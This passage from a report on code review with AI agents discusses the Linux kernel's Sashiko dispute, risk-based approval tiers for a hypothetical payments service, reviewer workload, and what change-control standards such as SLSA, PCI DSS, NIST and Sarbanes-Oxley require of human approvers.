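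He also argues that adding a human reviewer is no longer worth the time it takes. In CRBugBench, people caught roughly 36% of the public bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed. Catching those bugs probably justifies a tenth of a team's time for code that moves money, but probably not for a help page.

Sharing knowledge is a harder problem for Monperrus's argument. He cites research from Microsoft suggesting that human reviewers rarely find deep bugs and that review is mainly valuable for maintainable code and shared understanding. If so, a replacement has to provide those too. He suggests that agents write explanations when a change merges, but people learn from an explanation only if they read it. He accepts that colleagues would talk informally less and proposes pair programming and mentoring instead, which would take up some of the time saved.

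### What practitioners fear losing

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined what developers expect to lose. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and had language models label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then built a causal diagram by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. The material consists of opinions, and the 3,100 figure counts documents, not people. Some of the documents may be AI-written, and companies selling review tools wrote others.

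Much of the diagram concerns *comprehension debt*, the gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand. In the practitioners' account, reviewers read less closely because they have more and more changes to review. They then learn less about the code, which makes their next reviews worse. Shallow reading also weakens ownership, because people don't feel responsible for logic they haven't studied, and junior developers get less useful feedback. Reviewing skill also depends on coding skill, which may fade as developers write less code themselves.

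According to the study, practitioners report that comprehension debt can grow even when reviewers pay close attention, if they focus on what a change is for and not on how it works. For example, a reviewer could correctly approve the purpose of a new refund feature and still be unable to repair it during an outage. This casts doubt on the hope that AI will free reviewers for design questions.

These are hypotheses, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, and their measurements on GitHub show how hard it will be to test them. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. However, in 40.1% of cases the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Whether agent-written changes get more or less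 independent review than others depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author, which a team writing an approval policy must also decide.

### The case for a person on every change, and the Linux kernel dispute

Some of the Linux kernel's memory-management developers want a human expert involved in every change. They explained why in March 2026, during an argument about a new AI reviewer called Sashiko. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) announced that it would review all patches (changes sent by email) on the main kernel mailing list and several others, and that Google would pay for the computing. A post by irogers, who helped the team, quotes its finding that Sashiko caught 53% of the bugs in a test set of 1,000 recent kernel issues.

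Three days after the announcement, Andrew Morton, who merges memory-management patches, wrote that he was now holding them back until Sashiko had looked at them. He soon said that he would merge no patch until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. In the thread Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the area's most active reviewers, objected that about half of Sashiko's comments were wrong or irrelevant, and that overworked reviewers would have to filter those out. Pedro Falcato asked in the same thread why an AI review should be compulsory when a review by the code's own maintainers was not.

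Morton defended his rule with a count of authors' replies. In 22 of the 25 replies the author agreed that the patches needed changes, in two the author did not, and one was unclear. Stoakes answered that this method counted a review as correct even if only one of its comments was correct. Both men could be right. If each comment has a 50% chance of being valid and a review contains three independent comments, there is an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) that at least one is valid, which is close to Morton's 88%. His figure is a good reason to read Sashiko's reviews, but it doesn't justify making authors answer every comment.

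Stoakes also asked what would happen if Sashiko's findings conflicted with a maintainer's view, or if each run produced new ones. He proposed that *sub-maintainers*, the people responsible for particular parts of the code, make the decisions and normally consider only Sashiko's critical and high-severity findings. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to address every finding from a language model, but thought it reasonable to require answers to the serious ones.

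Falcato's own rule was that no patch should be accepted unless a maintainer wrote it or the responsible maintainers and reviewers approved it. Mike Rapoport, another maintainer, made a strong argument for such a rule, which is that language models can detect possible bugs but cannot recognise code that will be hard to maintain. CRBugBench's results partly support this, since people did much better than agents on maintainability problems. Another advantage of a universal rule is that nobody needs to predict which changes are dangerous, which even Meta's risk score does imperfectly.

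The rule works only if reviewers have time to read the changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers responded to a surge in volume by approving far more changes without comment. The kernel's reviewers faced a similar surge, and Stoakes later gave up several of his roles. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that low-quality AI patches had become "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". Supporters of a universal rule would need to show that reviewers still find defects at the current volume, because a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the change.

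Other kernel developers have made different choices about AI review:

- Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, wrote that the developers of the ext4 file system had decided to welcome Sashiko's reports on their mailing list.
- *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile* (2026), a proposed guideline for the DAMON memory-monitoring tool, only encourages authors to check the AI reviews and share their opinions.
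- A networking maintainer's message, quoted by davidgerard, describes running several companies' best models on each patch, which removes some hallucinations.

AI reviewers still raise false alarms. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, argues that a convincing invented bug can be worse than a missed one, because a maintainer has to disprove it. Valid comments can also cause trouble. Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026) reports that Torvalds, the kernel's creator, complained about trivial fixes arriving late in the release process, some of them prompted by AI reviews. He still supports the tools, and in a July message quoted by Willison (2026), he told developers who object to AI that they could copy the project and run their own version, or walk away.

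Morton's rule would have let an AI reviewer block a patch but not approve one. Evidence that Sashiko's objections are worth reading therefore does not show that a patch can be merged just because Sashiko raised none.

### Matching review to risk

Bhati argues that the mix of manual and automated review should vary with a change's risk. A high-risk change might need independent code analysis, tests written by both people and models, a check by the code's owner and a canary release, while a correction to documentation needs far less. This lets a team focus its limited attention where mistakes would do the most harm. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also expect this to be faster than sending every change to a person.

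The approach depends on sorting changes into the right tiers. Its supporters need to show that changes in the lowest tier rarely cause harm once people stop reviewing them, which an audit of approved changes can measure. The most serious objection is that the dangerous mistakes are the ones that look routine, such as the one-line change at Anthropic that would have broken authentication and the outdated wiki page behind one of Amazon's incidents.

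Companies use several criteria to draw the line, often in combination.

| Criterion | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File | GitHub lets administrators restrict Copilot's approvals to chosen paths | An unlisted file can affect a sensitive system |
| Author | Amazon reportedly planned senior approval for junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, but denied adopting the rule | It is often unclear how much of a change AI wrote |
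| Risk score | Vercel merged changes that a model labelled low-risk | The model mislabels some dangerous changes |
| Reversibility | The Claude Code team requires no human approval for many additions behind a feature flag | Switching a feature off doesn't repair data it has altered |
| Regulation | Meta keeps code covered by financial-reporting law out of its automatic system | Much harmful code is unregulated |

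Authorship is probably the weakest of these criteria, because an engineer can retype an AI's suggestion and an agent can carry out a person's exact design. Labels identifying AI-assisted code may also disappear. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that the project is changing its policy so that authors no longer have to disclose their use of AI tools. An author's experience with the code is more informative, though even experts make mistakes in code they know well.

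A sensible approach is to set a minimum number of human approvals using fixed rules about which files a change touches and how easily it can be reversed, and to let a risk model raise that number but never lower it. If the model underestimates a change's risk, the fixed minimum still applies, and if it overestimates the risk, the team loses a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Approval tiers for a payments service

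The table below applies this approach to a hypothetical company that takes card payments for online shops. In every row, the automated tests and the AI review have already run and found no serious problem.

| Change | Human approvals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or layout in documentation | 0 | A mistake does little harm and is easy to correct |
| Instructions for outages, or for coding agents | 1 | People and agents act on them, and no test rejects a wrong sentence |
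| New tests | 0 | They don't alter the live service, and a bad one can be removed |
| Deleted or weakened tests | 1 | A missing test cannot fail, so later defects could pass unnoticed |
| New feature behind a flag that is off | 0 | Customers cannot reach it yet |
| Switching that flag on | 1 | This is when the feature starts to affect customers |
| Appearance of the checkout page | 1 | A hidden button stops sales, but a rollback restores it |
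| Fees, refunds or currency conversion | 2 | A wrong amount triggers no error, and a rollback doesn't return the money |
| Access permissions, CI settings or the approval policy | 2 | The change could weaken the other checks |
| Database migration that adds an optional column | 1 | Existing code can ignore the column, but the change may still slow or lock the database |
| Database migration that deletes or rewrites data | 2, plus a tested restore | Reverting the code doesn't bring the data back |

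A *database migration* changes the structure or contents of stored data. The two migration rows differ because one kind of migration can usually be undone and the other may not be. File paths alone can't distinguish them, so the team could use a simple program to check for commands that delete or rewrite data, and require two approvals whenever the program can't classify a migration.

A change that fits several rows should get the highest number of approvals that any of them requires. Otherwise an agent asked to improve the refund instructions could also alter how refunds are rounded, and the whole change might pass as documentation. A change behind a feature flag can skip approval only if the new code cannot run while the flag is off. If the change also edits a function that existing payments use, it belongs in a row that requires more approvals.

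Fixed rules are worth having even if a model sorts changes well. If the company makes 20 changes a week that need two approvals, and a model wrongly puts 2% of them in a lower tier, about 21 changes a year would get too little review. A rule that assigns every change in the refunds directory to the two-approval tier would catch any of these made there, however the model classified them.

The tiers save less reviewing than they might appear to. Suppose ten engineers make 200 changes a week, of which 90 need no approval, 90 need one and 20 need two. That is 130 approvals, or 2.6 per engineer per working day, compared with four if every change needed one approval. If volume triples and the mix stays the same, the load rises to 7.8 a day. The company would then have to move more kinds of change into the lowest tier, find more reviewers or merge less. It should choose openly, because otherwise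 reviewers will cope with the load by reading less.

### What makes an approval more than a formality

A tier that requires two approvals adds little if both people approve the change without reading it. Five conditions should make approval more meaningful, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best direct evidence for *a named owner* comes from the kernel dispute. Rapoport measured the share of memory-management patches merged without any recorded review, excluding DAMON, which largely has a single maintainer. The share ranged from 24% to 40% over six releases, then from 9% to 14% over the next four, after the project appointed sub-maintainers for particular parts of the code in 2025. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the release just before the appointments was the worst of the ten, so some improvement was likely anyway, although all four later releases had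 a lower share than any of the earlier six. Some of the recorded reviews may also have been superficial.

However, owners can become overloaded. Stoakes found that, of the reviewed patches Morton merged after those appointments, David Hildenbrand had approved 21% and he himself had approved 16%. Stoakes also said that he had cut back his reviewing for a couple of months, partly because of burnout. An ownership rule therefore needs at least one deputy for each area.

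*Keeping changes small* also has reasonable support. In CRBugBench, agents were less likely to catch bugs in larger changes, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research linking the size and spread of a change to how well people find defects. But related code, such as a database migration and the code that depends on it, may be safer to review together, even if it has to be released separately.

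The evidence for *a limit on daily load* is indirect. One practitioner quoted in the 3,100 documents imagines an engineer reviewing 200 AI-generated changes in a sprint, and expects the engineer to skim. Over a typical two-week sprint, that is 20 changes a day, or five hours of reading at 15 minutes each. Surveys and company records also suggest that people read less carefully under pressure. But none of the studies discussed here set a cap and measured whether reviewers then caught more defects, so any particular number is a guess. A team could find its own limit by adding known bugs to reviewers' queues and checking whether reviewers miss more of them on busy days.

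*Searching for defects before reading the AI's findings* should reduce the steering that Tufano and colleagues observed. They recommend this order but did not test it. A review tool could make this order easy to follow by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has submitted a first pass. For the two-approval rows in the table, hiding the comments from only one of the two reviewers would take less effort.

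People who approve changes need the power to stop a release. The case for this rests more on logic than evidence, since a person who can't refuse a change is only being notified of it. In the Linux kernel, sub-maintainers for memory management could object to patches, but their approval wasn't required for merging. By Stoakes's count, 229 of 1,358 memory-management patches (17%) reached the main version of Linux over about six releases, including one still in progress, without a sub-maintainer having written or approved them. In a company, the release system should enforce a refusal, and managers should not count refusals against a reviewer's productivity.

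### What change-control rules require of a second person

Some teams assume that regulation already requires a person to approve every change. Four widely used sets of rules are less uniform than that.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering. Level 4, the highest level of its source requirements, calls for two trusted persons to agree to each change on a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an automated approver can't be either of them. If an agent submits a change under its own identity, two people have to review it. The lower levels don't require a second person.

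PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, would apply to the company in the example. Version 4.0.1 requires companies to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release, either manually or with automated tools. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result. The standard separately requires documented approval of production changes by "authorized parties". An automated tool can therefore do the review, but the standard is unclear on whether it can also count as an authorised party. A company that wants a tool to approve changes should ask its assessor first.

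The US standards agency NIST is more permissive. Its Secure Software Development Framework, version 1.1, distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for problems. Each organisation can decide whether to use one or both. An AI reviewer performs analysis under these definitions, so an organisation can rely on it without a second person if its own policy allows that. The framework gives approval by a code owner as an example but does not require it.

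In the United States, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a public company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and for larger companies an outside auditor must also assess them. The section doesn't mention code review, but under auditing standards, control over program changes is part of the evidence that financial systems can be trusted. Under COSO, the most widely used control framework, companies should separate incompatible duties or find an alternative where separation is impractical. This usually means that a developer can't put a change into a financial system alone. None of these texts bans an automated approver, but the company would have to convince its auditor that the approver is an effective control.

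| Rules | Second person for every change? | Automated approver accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA source requirements, Level 4 | Yes | No |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Only if the code review is manual | For the review, yes; for change approval, unclear |
| NIST framework 1.1 | No | Yes, if the organisation's policy allows it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley controls | Not stated, but duties should be separate | Not ruled out; the auditor must be satisfied |

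An automated approver separates duties only if the author of a change can't control it. For example, a developer who could edit Claude Ship's policy file alone could loosen the policy, then merge a change to the refund code with a valid automated approval on record. The payments table therefore requires two people for any change to the approval policy. The same protection should cover the reviewer's instructions, its choice of model and the list of files that always need a person.
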